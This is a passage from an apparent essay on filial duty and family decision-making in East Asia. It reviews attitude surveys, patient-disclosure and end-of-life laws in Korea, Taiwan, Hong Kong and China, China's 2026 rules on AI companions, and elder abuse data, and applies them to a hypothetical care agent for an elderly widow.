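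Answers also depend on whose point of view people take. The Taiwan Social Change Survey has included questions about parents' living arrangements and finances since 1991. Up to 2016, people answering from the parents' point of view favoured parents living independently and supporting themselves, while those answering from the children's point of view favoured parents relying on their children, especially sons. The Chinese results on age fit this pattern, since older people were less likely to say that offspring should be responsible. In both places, parents seem to ask for less than children think they should give, so the widow who wants no fuss and the daughter who wants to know may be fairly typical.

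Much smaller studies suggest how views differ between countries. In *Cross-cultural metathemes of Chinese and Japanese university students' perspective on parental care*, Peng, Nakatani and colleagues (2023) ran focus groups with 19 students in each country. Both groups felt responsible for their parents and distrusted nursing homes. The Chinese students thought all children should share the work equally, whatever their sex or birth order, though about half of them had no siblings to share it with. The Japanese students thought the eldest child had more responsibility, and said people still expected women to do the caring despite widely accepting equality between the sexes. Nineteen students recruited through friends can't represent Japan, but some of them described what others expect without necessarily approving of it, a distinction that opinion polls often miss.

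### Two kinds of filial piety

Psychologists in Taiwan developed the dual model of filial piety, which separates two kinds of attitude that the Chinese score adds together. Bedford and Yeh (2019) describe the model in detail in *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety*. Reciprocal filial piety rests on gratitude and affection, and grows out of years of affectionate contact with a particular parent. Authoritarian filial piety requires obedience, and includes suppressing one's own wishes, continuing the family line and protecting the family's reputation.

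Bedford and Yeh link the two kinds of filial piety to Chinese history. They argue that in Confucius's time, filial piety rested mainly on affection and on returning what one had received. From the Han dynasty onwards, rulers who wanted obedient subjects had an interest in stressing obedience to fathers.

A person can be high on both kinds, only one, or neither. People high on both find it fairly easy to reconcile their parents' needs with their own. Those high only on the reciprocal kind are close to their parents and experience care as love rather than sacrifice. Those high only on the authoritarian kind obey their parents but feel less close to them and often find it hard to satisfy them. People low on both tend to keep away from their parents.

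The usual questionnaire has 16 statements, eight reciprocal and eight authoritarian. Respondents rate how important it is, for example, to "be concerned about my parents' health" (reciprocal) or to "give up my aspirations to meet my parents' expectations" (authoritarian). Adding up the ratings in each set gives two scores.

Earlier researchers reached opposite conclusions about filial piety because they measured different parts of it. Those who measured obedience found that filial piety was declining and was associated with anxiety and a lack of independence. Those who measured affection and support found that it was holding up and was associated with warmth and harmony. Bedford and Yeh think both groups were right about what they measured. They expect authoritarian filial piety to change with society and reciprocal filial piety to stay fairly stable.

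The model is less helpful to the thesis about family duties than it first appears, because it has no obvious place for the duty that Sommers and Keller defend. It puts role obligations mainly under authoritarian filial piety, as part of obedience to a family hierarchy, and treats reciprocal filial piety as a bond between two individuals of equal status. But the widow's son may owe her a visit because he is her son, even though she has no authority over him and he feels no great affection for her. The questionnaire can't distinguish this duty from affection either. A son who rates concern for his parents' health as extremely important scores high on reciprocal filial piety, whether he is moved by love or by a sense of what sons ought to do.

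Bedford and Yeh report that Chinese authorities have promoted contracts in which adult children promise to support their parents and face legal action if they don't. Some local governments have required children to take their parents for a monthly haircut. According to a study that Bedford and Yeh cite, the contracts made care less spontaneous and affectionate and led to more family lawsuits. A care agent that recorded how often a son rang his mother might also make his calls less spontaneous and affectionate.

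### Whether filial piety is distinctively East Asian

If reciprocal filial piety is as universal as Bedford and Yeh believe, people outside Asia should score about as high on it as people in Asia. Li, Singh and Keerthigha (2021), in *A Cross-Cultural Study of Filial Piety and Palliative Care Knowledge*, gave the questionnaire to 224 people in Singapore and 182 in Australia in 2020. The average reciprocal scores were 34.44 out of 48 in Singapore and 34.17 in Australia, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Singaporeans scored higher on authoritarian filial piety, with 21.56 against 19.39, a fairly small difference of 0.37 standard deviations. Both groups rated the authoritarian statements below 3 out of 6 on average, so neither was very keen on obedience.

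The study has several weaknesses as a test of Confucian values. Its participants were 27 years old on average and more than half were students, so few could have had frail parents. Indians made up 44.6% of the Singapore group, and Confucius is not the main source of Indian ideas about parents. The sample was also too small to rule out a slight difference in reciprocal filial piety, though it was large enough to rule out a big one.

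The two groups also seem to have used parts of the questionnaire differently. For the averages to be comparable, a Singaporean and an Australian with the same underlying attitude should give each statement the same rating. Li and colleagues found that this didn't hold for the whole questionnaire, and their statistical model fitted only after they relaxed this requirement for six of the 16 statements. Small differences in the totals could therefore partly reflect how people use the rating scale.

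*Applying the Dual Filial Piety Model in the United States* (Lim, Lau and Cheng, 2022) avoids some of these problems and reaches almost the same result. Lim, Lau and Cheng recruited 276 Americans online and analysed 252 of them, after removing people with extreme scores. Their average age was about 40, and the Asian and Caucasian Americans seemed to use the questionnaire in the same way. On a seven-point scale, Asian Americans averaged 5.76 for reciprocal filial piety and Caucasian Americans 5.81. For authoritarian filial piety, Asian Americans averaged 3.54 and Caucasian Americans 3.10, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. The two groups had identical averages on a separate measure of attitudes towards caring for elderly parents.

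Lim and colleagues conclude that collectivism, the tendency to put the group's goals and decisions before one's own, predicts filial piety and that ethnicity doesn't. This is right for reciprocal filial piety, but it overstates their results for authoritarian filial piety, because Asian Americans still scored about 0.3 points higher on it after the researchers allowed for collectivism. Collectivism explains some of the variation between individuals within each group, but it couldn't have explained much of the gap between the two groups, since they were almost equally collectivist.

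They also cite studies that contradicted the usual expectation. In one, Americans were more likely than Japanese people to agree that children should make sacrifices to support their parents. In another, Caucasian Americans felt more obligation to their parents than Japanese Americans did.

The wish to look after one's parents is probably not distinctively East Asian, although deference to them is somewhat more common among people of Asian descent. This somewhat supports the thesis, because it suggests that a duty of care could make sense to families in Sydney or Chicago. It also makes the thesis harder to defend by appealing to a special East Asian consensus.

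### From what people endorse to what they owe

Even a perfect survey of what people believe about filial duty wouldn't show what children owe. Kim reports that 64.7% of Korea Welfare Panel respondents in 2007 agreed that mothers should care for young children at home, and 33.83% agreed in 2025. Hardly anyone would conclude from these figures that Korean mothers had a duty to stay at home in 2007 and that it had weakened by 2025. The fall from 52.6% to 20.63% is equally weak evidence that children's duties have shrunk. Confucius complained that people of his day thought feeding their parents was enough, which would have been the majority answer in a survey.

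People also do not always practise the norms they endorse. Among Koreans aged 40 to 64, 64.4% say spouses should share housework equally, but only 22.1% say they do.

How far surveys bear on duty depends on which account of duty is correct. They matter most on Sommers's account. But that account is based on what parents expect of their own children, whereas most of these surveys record what adults of all ages think about parents in general. The results from Taiwan and China suggest that parents expect less than their children suppose, at least in housing and money. If so, Sommers's account implies that many conscientious children owe less than they think. This conclusion is tentative, since a parent may expect little because she has given up hoping for more.

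The surveys have little bearing on Keller's view, because a question about *buyang* mostly concerns goods that a pension or a nurse could supply, not the special goods that only a parent's own children can give.

Hardimon judges a role by whether people would accept it on reflection. A survey answer given in a few seconds involves little reflection. Still, when people who have spent years caring for their parents reject the idea that children should do it alone, that is some evidence that the role was too demanding. A defender of family duties should probably accept this and claim only that children owe a share of the care.

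The surveys also barely cover two of the three questions raised by the widow's fall. They show who people think should provide or pay for care, but not who should decide about it or who should know. The dual model's questionnaire comes closest to covering who should decide. It includes statements about letting parents manage one's income before marriage and not marrying someone they dislike, but these concern parents' authority over their children. A daughter who agreed with all of them would have more reason than most to keep quiet about the fall, as her mother wishes. Surveys about telling patients their diagnosis are more relevant to who should know, though a diagnosis is much more serious than a harmless fall.

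### Guessing a family's norms from its nationality

The surveys suggest that giving a care agent different defaults in different countries, such as more family duty in Seoul and more individual choice in Sydney, would often be wrong. An agent that assumed a Korean family wanted the children to bear sole responsibility would match the views of only about one in five of the panel's respondents. "Shared responsibility" would be a better guess, but it would still be wrong for about a third of Koreans aged 40 to 64. If the widow's son and daughter were two Koreans of that age with unrelated views, the guess would be right about both of them only 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65). Siblings presumably agree more often than strangers, which would raise that figure.

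Comparing countries helps even less. With a difference of 0.37 standard deviations, a randomly chosen Singaporean would have a higher authoritarian score than a randomly chosen Australian roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Knowing someone's country would barely help predict their reciprocal score.

Other facts about a person are more informative. In the American study, people's collectivism accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their reciprocal filial piety, while ethnicity accounted for almost none. In China, urban and rural views differ considerably. Circumstances may also change how people act on a shared norm. In *Filial norms and intergenerational support to aging parents in China and Taiwan*, Lin and Yi compared two societies that supposedly share filial norms. They suspected that distance, parents' demands and children's resources would change how those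 norms affected the support children gave.

Guessing from nationality can be unfair even when the guess is accurate. If most Japanese families still expect daughters to do the caring, a device that sent every request for help to the daughter would fit the statistics, but it would also make it easier for her brother to do nothing. Peng's students noticed this expectation without clearly endorsing it. A daughter in Osaka may resent it as much as one in Chicago would, and the device could find out by asking her.

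## How law and medicine in East Asia divide decisions between patient and family

East Asian hospitals have often consulted an elderly patient's children instead of the patient. A doctor who found advanced cancer in an 81-year-old woman might tell her son first and let him decide whether she should know. Her relatives would then agree to her treatment, with her or in her place. This practice is called family consent, and courts and legislatures have been working out how much of it to keep for about thirty years.

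### Fan's two principles of autonomy

The best-known philosophical defence of family consent is *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997) by the Confucian bioethicist Ruiping Fan. Fan argued that the Western and East Asian principles of autonomy have no common core, whereas most bioethicists held that respect for autonomy is a single principle that cultures apply differently. Under the Western principle, the patient decides. This principle is based on the value of independence and the idea that what is good for her depends largely on what she wants. Under the East Asian principle, the family decides, including the patient, based on the value of harmonious dependence and the idea that her good is something her relatives can be right or wrong about.

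Fan wants the patient and her relatives to reach agreement, so neither side can decide alone. Applied to the widow's fall, this would mean that the widow, who wants it kept quiet, and her daughter, who wants news of her mother, should talk it over. But they can't discuss whether to mention the fall unless the daughter already knows about it. A rule that families decide together therefore works only if everyone in the family knows what they are deciding.

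This is awkward for Fan, because in *Truth Telling in Medicine* (2004) he and Benfu Li defend hiding a diagnosis from a patient when her family judges that best for her. A woman who doesn't know she has cancer can't take part in her family's decision about it. Fan could reply that she has entrusted such matters to her children, as many old people do. That may well be true, but then the family's authority comes from her, and a doctor could check by asking her in advance how much she wants to hear.

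Daniel Fu-Chang Tsai, a Taiwanese doctor and ethicist, objects to Fan's reading of Confucius. In *How Should Doctors Approach Patients?* (2001), he argues that a person in the Confucian texts lives in relationships but also cultivates herself and makes her own moral choices, so the texts don't favour the family over the patient. In *Medical Ethics in China* (2011), Jing-Bao Nie finds celebrated doctors in old Chinese sources telling patients directly that they would die, which suggests that hiding a terminal prognosis from the patient is not an ancient Chinese rule.

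Western doctors also used to conceal cancer diagnoses from patients. In a 1961 survey by Donald Oken, about 90% of the American doctors who replied preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. Since American doctors changed their views in under twenty years, concealment in Seoul or Shanghai may reflect a stage in the history of medicine as much as a principle. Fan's argument doesn't depend on this history, though, because the age of a practice doesn't determine whether it is right.

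### Who wants the patient to know

Leslie Blackhall and colleagues made an early attempt to measure these differences in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995). They interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups.

| Share agreeing | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
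| Tell the patient of metastatic cancer | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| Tell the patient the illness is terminal | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| Patient should decide about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

The gap between Korean and European Americans was much larger than the differences in filial piety measured by questionnaires. But Mexican Americans also leaned towards the family, which Confucianism doesn't explain, and Korean Americans were almost evenly split on whether to tell a patient about cancer.

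In every group, more people wanted the patient to know about the cancer than wanted her to decide about life support. Among the Korean Americans, at least 19% must have thought that a patient should hear her diagnosis but that someone else should decide about life support. So ordinary people separate knowing from deciding, although Fan's principle combines the two.

Blackhall's respondents were mostly thinking about patients in general. Studies that survey patients and relatives separately find that they often disagree about what a patient should be told. In Korea, Young Ho Yun and colleagues (2004) found that 96.1% of cancer patients, but only 76.9% of family members, thought a patient should be told that her illness is terminal. In China, Yu Jiang and colleagues (2007) found a wider gap, with 60.5% of patients and 34.4% of relatives in favour of telling her. For early-stage cancer, 90.8%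 of patients and 69.9% of relatives were in favour.

If the Chinese figures on terminal illness held for patients paired with their own relatives, the two would disagree in at least 26% of families. The true rate would probably be higher, because some relatives want disclosure when the patient doesn't, and those cases offset the opposite disagreements in the averages. These studies are about twenty years old and include only patients well enough to answer questions. Still, it's hard to see how relatives could speak reliably for patients on this subject if they are that much less willing to have the patient told.

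Relatives who conceal the truth are not indifferent. *Association of filial attitude, filial behavior and death literacy* (Ng, Che and colleagues, 2024) describes children who fear that raising death with a dying parent would be unfilial, like a bird of ill omen flying over the bed. The study asked 3,052 people in Hong Kong, Macao and three cities in Guangdong how far they agreed with various filial acts towards a dying parent and how inclined they would be to carry them out. People were slightly more inclined to comfort their parents, accept their death and spend the last days with them than their stated attitudes suggested. Disclosing bad news was the only act they were less inclined to carry out, with an average of 4.65 for inclination to act and 5.10 for attitude.

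The respondents were 28 years old on average and more than half were students, so most were describing a deathbed they had only imagined. But the pattern is believable. Quite a few children seem to think they should tell a parent the truth but doubt that they could.

Chinese law leaves room for this reluctance. Article 1219 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires doctors to explain an illness and its treatment to the patient and to get her explicit consent to surgery. If telling her is impossible or "inappropriate", they must inform her close relatives and get their consent instead. The article doesn't define "inappropriate", so a son who thinks the news would devastate his mother can ask the doctor to treat telling her as inappropriate.

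The widow's case is the reverse, since a parent is keeping something from her child. The hospital studies give some reason to think that people who stay silent to protect someone misjudge what that person wants, and that the daughter would rather know. But they don't show that she has the same claim to be told as a patient does. A patient needs her diagnosis to make decisions about her own body, while the daughter would be learning about her mother's fall.

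### Witnesses before deciders in Korea

South Korea has gone furthest in writing down an order of authority between patient and family. This began in 1997, when doctors at Boramae Hospital took a man with a brain injury off a ventilator at his wife's request. In 2004 the courts convicted them of being accessories to murder. According to *From cultural constraints to structural resilience*, doctors then continued aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis, and relatives had to choose between prolonging a parent's suffering and risking prosecution. The "Grandmother Kim" case changed the debate. Her children asked a court to let doctors remove her ventilator, and in 2009 the Supreme Court agreed, relying on what she had said about such machines when her husband was dying.

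South Korea's legislature passed the Life-Sustaining Treatment Decisions Act in February 2016, and it took effect two years later (Ha, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Trends in Life-Sustaining Treatment Decisions and Their Implementation*). The Act lets doctors withhold or withdraw treatments such as ventilators and dialysis from a patient who is close to death. They must first look for the patient's own statement, either an advance directive she wrote earlier or a plan she drew up with her doctor once she was ill. If there is none and she can't speak for herself, two relatives can give consistent accounts of what she wanted. The family may decide only if nobody knows what she wanted, and they must agree unanimously, according to *Changes in Pediatric End-of-Life Process After the Enforcement of the Act*.

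By autumn 2025, doctors had carried out more than 450,000 such decisions. The Asia Business Daily's *Cumulative Discontinuation of Life-Sustaining Treatment Surpasses 450,000 Cases* breaks them down by route, and the shares below are calculated from its counts.

| Basis for the decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's advance directive | 50,130 | 11.0% |
| Plan made by patient and doctor | 145,662 | 32.1% |
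| Relatives' testimony about her wishes | 146,770 | 32.3% |
| Unanimous family agreement | 111,223 | 24.5% |

Relatives supplied the answer in 57% of cases, but that figure overstates the role of family consent. When two relatives testify, they act as witnesses. Under the law, they must report what the patient wanted, not what they think would be best for her. If they testify honestly, about three quarters of these decisions followed the patient's wishes. Nobody can verify their testimony, though, and a son worn out by months at the bedside may be more inclined to recall his mother once saying she hated hospitals.

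Decisions increasingly follow the patient's own statement. The share that did so was 32.5% in 2018 and 43% for the whole period to 2025, according to the Asia Business Daily, so the recent yearly figures must be higher. Advance directives alone rose from 0.8% in 2018 to 18.5% in a recent year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *A dignified end, chosen in advance*. Ha and colleagues found the same trend in insurance claims up to September 2023. Before the pandemic, monthly claims grew by about 4 a month for patients with an advance statement and by about 53 for patients who couldn't express a wish and whose doctors turned to relatives. From 2022, their estimates imply growth of about 18 a month for the first group and about 2 for the second. Claims are an imperfect guide because some hospitals file the forms only when they stop a treatment, not when they decide against starting one.

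*Impact of consultation-based hospice palliative care team on self-determination respect rates* reports that the patient's own wishes settled 27.6% of cases at one large Korean hospital in 2021 and 43.2% in 2022, the year the hospital introduced a palliative care team that advised other wards. The rise needn't mean that Koreans have become individualists, because values don't change that fast. The most likely explanation is that someone started asking patients while they could still answer, though data from a single hospital with no comparison group can't prove that the team caused the rise.

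Some groups of South Koreans are more likely than others to record their own wishes about end-of-life treatment. By December 2025, 3.2 million people had registered an advance directive, 2.13 million of them women and 1.07 million men, according to The Star's *Over three million S. Koreans opt out of life-sustaining treatment* (2026). In a 2025 study, Lim Min-kyung, a researcher at Korea's health insurer, found that patients with advance directives were more likely to have high incomes than those whose families decided. Patients who decided for themselves also used hospice care more and had lower medical costs at the end of life. People who plan ahead may differ in other ways, so the directive itself may not explain the differences in hospice use and costs. The government's plan for 2026 would let people register online instead of in person, and Herald Business reports that it also opens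 talks on applying the law earlier in a terminal illness.

The family route also has problems. *End-of-life care among Koreans in critical care and community-dwelling Korean Americans* suggests that the Act may have strengthened families as the main decision-makers, and that it leaves people without close legal relatives in difficulty. Even a friend of forty years can't testify about a patient's wishes. Requiring unanimity also gives each child a veto. If the widow were dying in Seoul without having said what she wanted, her son, who rarely calls, would have as much say as his sister. The law gives him this power because he is her son, regardless of how he has treated her. This is a weakness of dividing authority by role, and the legislature partly avoided it by making the family's agreement the last resort.

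### Relatives in the room without a vote

In 2000, the Hospice Palliative Care Act made Taiwan the first place in Asia to allow patients to forgo life-sustaining treatment, according to The Asia Business Daily. The Patient Right to Autonomy Act, passed in December 2015 and in effect since January 2019, goes much further. It lets adults refuse life-sustaining treatment and tube feeding in advance, in case of terminal illness, irreversible coma, a permanent vegetative state, severe dementia, or other conditions that the health ministry lists. The inclusion of severe dementia matters a great deal for old people, because someone can live with it for years without being close to death.

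Taiwan's older Medical Care Act required doctors to inform the patient or her relatives, so they could inform only the relatives. Under the 2019 law, the patient has a right to know her diagnosis and options. Doctors may also inform her relatives unless she expressly objects, but the relatives may not obstruct her decisions.

But the law still involves her family. Before she signs an advance decision, she has to attend a consultation at a hospital or clinic, normally with at least one close relative. The relative hears what she wants and why, but has no say in the decision. This arrangement seems better than Fan's for a mother and daughter who disagree, because it gets them to talk without requiring the mother to give way. Its drawback is that some women will find it hard to refuse treatment in front of a crying daughter, and others have no relative they want in the room.

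Hong Kong gives relatives a smaller role. Its Advance Decision on Life-sustaining Treatment Ordinance, passed in November 2024 with an 18-month preparation period, lets a mentally capable adult refuse treatment in advance for use in terminal illness, irreversible coma or a similar end-stage condition. Two people must witness the document, and one must be a doctor. Neither may stand to inherit, evidently because legislators thought that even a loving child could have a financial interest in a parent's death. This rule prevents many children from acting as witnesses.

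Japan has no comparable statute. Under health ministry guidelines issued in 2007 and revised in 2018, decisions start from the patient's wishes, and relatives are asked to infer those wishes when she can't express them. Mainland China has no national law on living wills, but Shenzhen has recognised them since January 2023.

All these reforms give patients more say over their own care. But they mostly concern the last weeks or months of life, and they don't address most of what families argue about, such as whether a mother should move house or stop driving. They also only set out what the law permits. In practice, a doctor may still follow a son's wishes over his mother's because the son could complain after her death and she could not.

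### Duties that survive the change

Over the same period, legislatures kept children's duties to support their parents, and some added to them. China's 1996 Law on the Protection of the Rights and Interests of the Elderly requires adult children to support their parents financially, look after them in daily life and comfort them emotionally. Since a revision took effect in July 2013, Article 18 has also required family members who live apart from an old person to visit or send greetings often. That same month a court in Wuxi ordered a woman to visit her 77-year-old mother at least once every two months.

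Provinces continue to apply the law through their own rules, and Anhui's legislature revised its version in May 2024. The national law still doesn't define "often", and a visit from a daughter may not comfort a parent much if a judge ordered it. The duty to visit is therefore probably more useful as a public statement of what children owe their parents than as a rule for courts to enforce. It still recognises, like Keller's theory, that children owe their parents something money can't buy.

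Singapore's Maintenance of Parents Act, passed in 1995, covers only money. A parent aged 60 or over who can't meet basic needs such as food, housing and medical costs can ask a tribunal to order the children to pay an allowance. The tribunal considers what each child can afford, and it can reduce or refuse the claim if the parent abandoned, abused or neglected the child. In 2023 Parliament required parents with a record of such treatment to get the tribunal's permission before making a claim.

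Neither law gives children authority over the parents they support. China's law forbids children to interfere when an old parent divorces or remarries, and it lets parents choose their future guardians while they have capacity. A son who gives up his inheritance still has to support his parents.

In China and Singapore, a family's duty to care for a parent doesn't give it the right to make the parent's decisions, at least in law. This is fairly good evidence for a version of the thesis in which family duties bind children but leave decisions to parents, and evidence against any version in which those duties are a reason to let children decide. The statutes give less guidance on disclosure. Taiwan has a default for it, but a law that obliges a daughter to support her mother doesn't specify who must be told what.

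### China's rules for human-like AI

China's newest rules address what an AI service must tell a user's family. In December 2025 the country's internet regulator published a draft regulation on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, old users would have had to name a guardian or emergency contact when registering, and AI systems would have been barred from imitating their relatives (Singer and Sheehan 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). Providers would also have had to alert the contact promptly to threats to an old user's life, health or property (Mayer Brown 2026).

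Five agencies issued the final text, the Interim Measures, on April 10, 2026, and it took effect on July 15. It no longer bans imitating an old user's relatives. In the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, Article 14 forbids virtual relatives and virtual partners only for minors, so a company in China may offer an 80-year-old a virtual grandson. Article 15, on old people, requires providers to guide them in healthy use, display risks prominently, respond promptly to questions and requests for help, and protect their legal rights.

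Other articles of the Measures limit what the virtual grandson may do. Providers must make clear that the user is dealing with AI. They must not flatter users into emotional dependence that damages their real relationships, or aim to replace social contact. The Measures also encourage using the technology to provide companionship for older people. If a service imitated the widow's son, any damage to her relationship with him might depend on whether he still phoned her, which a regulator would find hard to establish.

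The agencies kept the emergency contact requirement and extended it from the young and the old to every user. Under Article 12, providers must require users to supply necessary details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Under Article 13, the provider must intervene and promptly reach the guardian or contact if a user is clearly in an extreme state that threatens life or health, such as attempting suicide, or is suffering or has already suffered a serious loss of property. The draft would have required a human to take over a conversation about self-harm, and Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's worry that a stranger's sudden arrival could make things worse. The final article instead calls for "assistance" and other necessary measures.

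A fall without injury probably doesn't meet this standard, so the widow's device could leave it unreported in the morning. If a swindler were emptying her bank account, the device would have to call her contact even if she told it not to. Article 16 also forbids providers from sharing a user's conversations without clear consent from the person who holds the rights in them, unless another law allows it. A daily summary for her daughter would need that consent, and nothing in the Measures lets the daughter's payments substitute for it.

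The articles don't require the contact to be a relative, so the widow could name her neighbour. The daughter will often set up the device and enter her own number. She may also register as the user, in which case the protections for "the user" would apply to her instead of the widow. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also notes that the Measures exclude services without ongoing emotional interaction. They would presumably not cover a plain fall sensor, though it may reveal more about the widow's nights than a chatbot does.

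Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, compared the draft with laws in New York and California in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026). Xin argues that the American laws let people choose their own relationships with AI and intervene only to prevent extremes such as suicide, whereas China's approach protects real social relationships and treats users as vulnerable. The final text still fits much of Xin's description of China's approach, but it has moved towards letting the user decide about virtual relatives for the elderly.

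It also sorts vulnerable people by age alone, which Dong and Wang (2026) criticize in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services*. A healthy 70-year-old gets the special protection for old people, but a 50-year-old with early dementia doesn't. The Civil Code, by contrast, considers both age and mental condition when determining legal capacity. Dong and Wang would add people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems as a protected group, and would require providers to get a contact person's consent before offering them emotional companionship. They also insist that the contact should advise rather than act as a barrier to the service, which is hard to reconcile with requiring consent. Under their proposed wording, an old woman in Shenzhen with depression might need her daughter's permission to talk to a companion chatbot, even though she can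 already refuse a ventilator in a living will.

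## Studies of abuse, strain and unequal care work within families

Under China's rules for human-like AI, the required alert about an old woman must go to her emergency contact, who may be a son who is taking her money. Any arrangement that gives relatives authority over an old person has this weakness, so it matters how often relatives abuse the people they look after.

### How common abuse is

*Abuse of older people* (World Health Organization, 2024) defines elder abuse as an act, or a failure to act, that harms or distresses an older person within a relationship where trust is expected. This covers theft, insults and neglect as well as violence. Its worldwide figure comes from a 2017 review by Yon, Mikton and colleagues, who pooled 52 studies from 28 countries. They estimated that 15.7% of people aged 60 or over living in the community had suffered some form of abuse in the past year.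 Psychological abuse was the most common form, at 11.6%, followed by financial abuse at 6.8%, neglect at 4.2% and physical abuse at 2.6%.

*Detecting Elder Abuse in an Italian Emergency Department* (Focardi, D'Onofrio and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer pooled estimate of 27.6%, with financial abuse at 11.7% and neglect at 19.3%. Neglect is very unlikely to have more than quadrupled in a few years, so much of the difference probably comes from what researchers counted.

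*Prevalence of elder abuse and victim-related risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Du and Chen, 2021) reports a spring 2020 survey of 10,362 people aged 65 or over in three counties of Hunan province, China. Interviewers spoke to each person alone and asked whether family members had done any of eight things in the past year, such as hitting them, threatening them, feeding them badly or not letting them leave the house. In Hunan, 15.4% reported at least one of these, compared with 13.3% in a 2010 national survey that used the same questions. About 6.2% reported financial abuse, compared with 2.8% in the national survey. The pandemic may have caused some of this increase, but three counties can't represent the whole country.

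The Hunan question about money puts relatives who embezzle an old person's savings in the same category as relatives who don't provide basic living expenses. The questionnaire also counts long-term refusal to visit, greet or speak to an old person as emotional abuse. Its writers evidently assumed that children owe their parents money and company, so they were partly measuring failure to meet family duties.

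Du and Chen cite a survey estimate of 6.3% for Korea. Official figures are much lower everywhere because they include only cases that someone reported and an agency confirmed. Korea's protection agencies confirmed 7,973 cases from 26,578 reports in 2025, according to Herald Business. Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) reports that municipalities confirmed 17,133 cases of abuse by family carers in the year to March 2025, or about one for every 2,000 of the country's roughly 36 million people aged 65 or over. Municipalities that did more to prevent abuse recorded more cases per older resident, presumably because they looked harder.

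Official figures undercount financial abuse especially badly. The Social Welfare Department's *Statistics on Elder Abuse Cases* lists 359 new cases in Hong Kong in 2025, of which 67.4% were physical and 7.5% financial. In the Hunan survey, about 40% of the people who reported abuse reported financial abuse. The definitions differ, but neighbours and doctors can also notice physical injuries much more easily than missing pension money.

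Old people, too, may underreport abuse to interviewers. *Unmasking Elder Abuse* describes a Spanish study in which 1.5% of dependent old people said they had been victims, while 4.6% of carers of dependent old people admitted mistreating the person in their care within the year. Carers are unlikely to exaggerate this, so the lower figure is probably less accurate.

### Which relatives commit it

Relatives commit most of the abuse in these studies, but their share depends heavily on whom researchers include. *Detecting Elder Abuse in an Italian Emergency Department* puts it at 93.8% among cases at a Florence hospital, after excluding assaults by strangers. *Caregiver Abuse of Chicago Chinese Older Adults in a Community-Dwelling Population* cites an American estimate of about 90%, from 1996 data on old people in family settings. Japan's figures compare family carers with care staff and leave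 out telephone swindlers. Care staff accounted for only 1,220 confirmed cases.

In Japan, sons made up 38.9% of the 18,312 family abusers, husbands 23.0%, daughters 19.3%, wives 7.1% and sons' wives 2.2%. In Korea, spouses made up 39.4% and sons 23.5%. Sons outnumbered spouses there as recently as 2021, but more old couples now live apart from their children. Husbands and sons, the relatives with most authority in the old hierarchy, thus commit a large part of the abuse that officials confirm. In families where abuse occurs, a care agent that settled disagreements by deferring to the senior man would quite often defer to the abuser.

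It would also be wrong to suspect every son of abuse, since Yon and colleagues estimate that about five in six old people suffered none in the past year. But if a company sold a care agent to 100,000 households with one old person each, the same estimate implies that about 15,700 of those people would have suffered abuse in the past year, and the company couldn't know in advance which ones.

According to WHO, abusers often depend on their victims, frequently for money, and people who live alone are less likely to suffer abuse. In Japan, 85.7% of victims lived with their abuser, and 54.1% lived only with their abuser. The widow's daughter, who lives in another city and pays for the device, doesn't fit this pattern. A 55-year-old son who has moved back in and lives on his mother's pension fits it much better, and he is also the person most likely to be at home when the device arrives.

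The risk of financial abuse rises as old people become less able to watch their own money. Among abuse victims in Japan, financial abuse had affected 14.4% of those with the lightest certified need for support and 23.6% of those with the heaviest need for care. In Hunan, 25.9% of people with the lowest cognitive scores reported some kind of abuse, compared with 13.9% of those with the highest. Families usually take over an old person's decisions when her abilities fail, which is also when she is least able to notice theft.

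Moving authority from families to institutions wouldn't obviously help. WHO reports that 64.2% of staff in institutions admitted to some form of abuse in the past year. The share of residents who suffer abuse may be different, since one carer may look after dozens of them, but the rate among staff is far too high to treat nursing homes as a safe default.

### Who does the caring

Women do most of the hands-on care in the Chinese studies. In *Trends in women's informal eldercare in China, 1991–2011*, Luo and Chui (2018) cite evidence that daughters are more likely to give their parents direct care and sons more likely to give money. Their own data come from 14,433 married, widowed or divorced women aged 18 to 52, who reported whether they had helped a parent or parent-in-law with daily life or shopping in the past week. Women were more likely to have helped as they got older, in later survey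 years and in later generations. Educated and urban women were also more likely to help, which does not fit well with the idea that modern life erodes filial duty.

Luo and Chui conclude that filial piety is stable or even reviving. Another possible explanation is that these women had fewer siblings to share the work with. The survey can't show whether men were also doing more, because its eldercare questions were only for women.

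*‘It Should Be All Hands on Deck’* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the strain on family carers, drawing on interviews with 17 old people, 11 family carers and 16 doctors and nurses in two cities in Zhejiang province. Eight of the 11 carers were women, and their average age was 68. One carer, whose spouse was severely disabled, said, "I don't have the strength anymore." Others described spending much of the household's income on medicines, or having to learn to nurse a parent with almost no help.

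The old people and carers described filial piety as "both a moral pillar and a source of stress". It gave carers a reason to carry on but made them reluctant to bring in anyone else. One child decided against hiring a carer because the parent wouldn't feel at ease with a stranger. Some of the old people felt the same way, which makes it hard for a daughter to take a day off without feeling she has failed someone.

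The study by Mao and colleagues may understate the strain. They found the carers through old people who had already agreed to take part, so families on bad terms were less likely to be included. Six of the 11 carers were spouses, so not all of the duty described in the study is filial.

Strain can contribute to abuse as well as harm carers' health. Japanese officials recorded carer fatigue or stress as a factor in 57.2% of cases of abuse by family carers, and the victim's dementia symptoms in 58.1%. A care agent that kept reminding a worn-out daughter of her duties might make her mother less safe. WHO lists services that relieve carers among the most promising ways of preventing abuse, though it considers the evidence for most measures limited.

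### Children first, parents in a crisis

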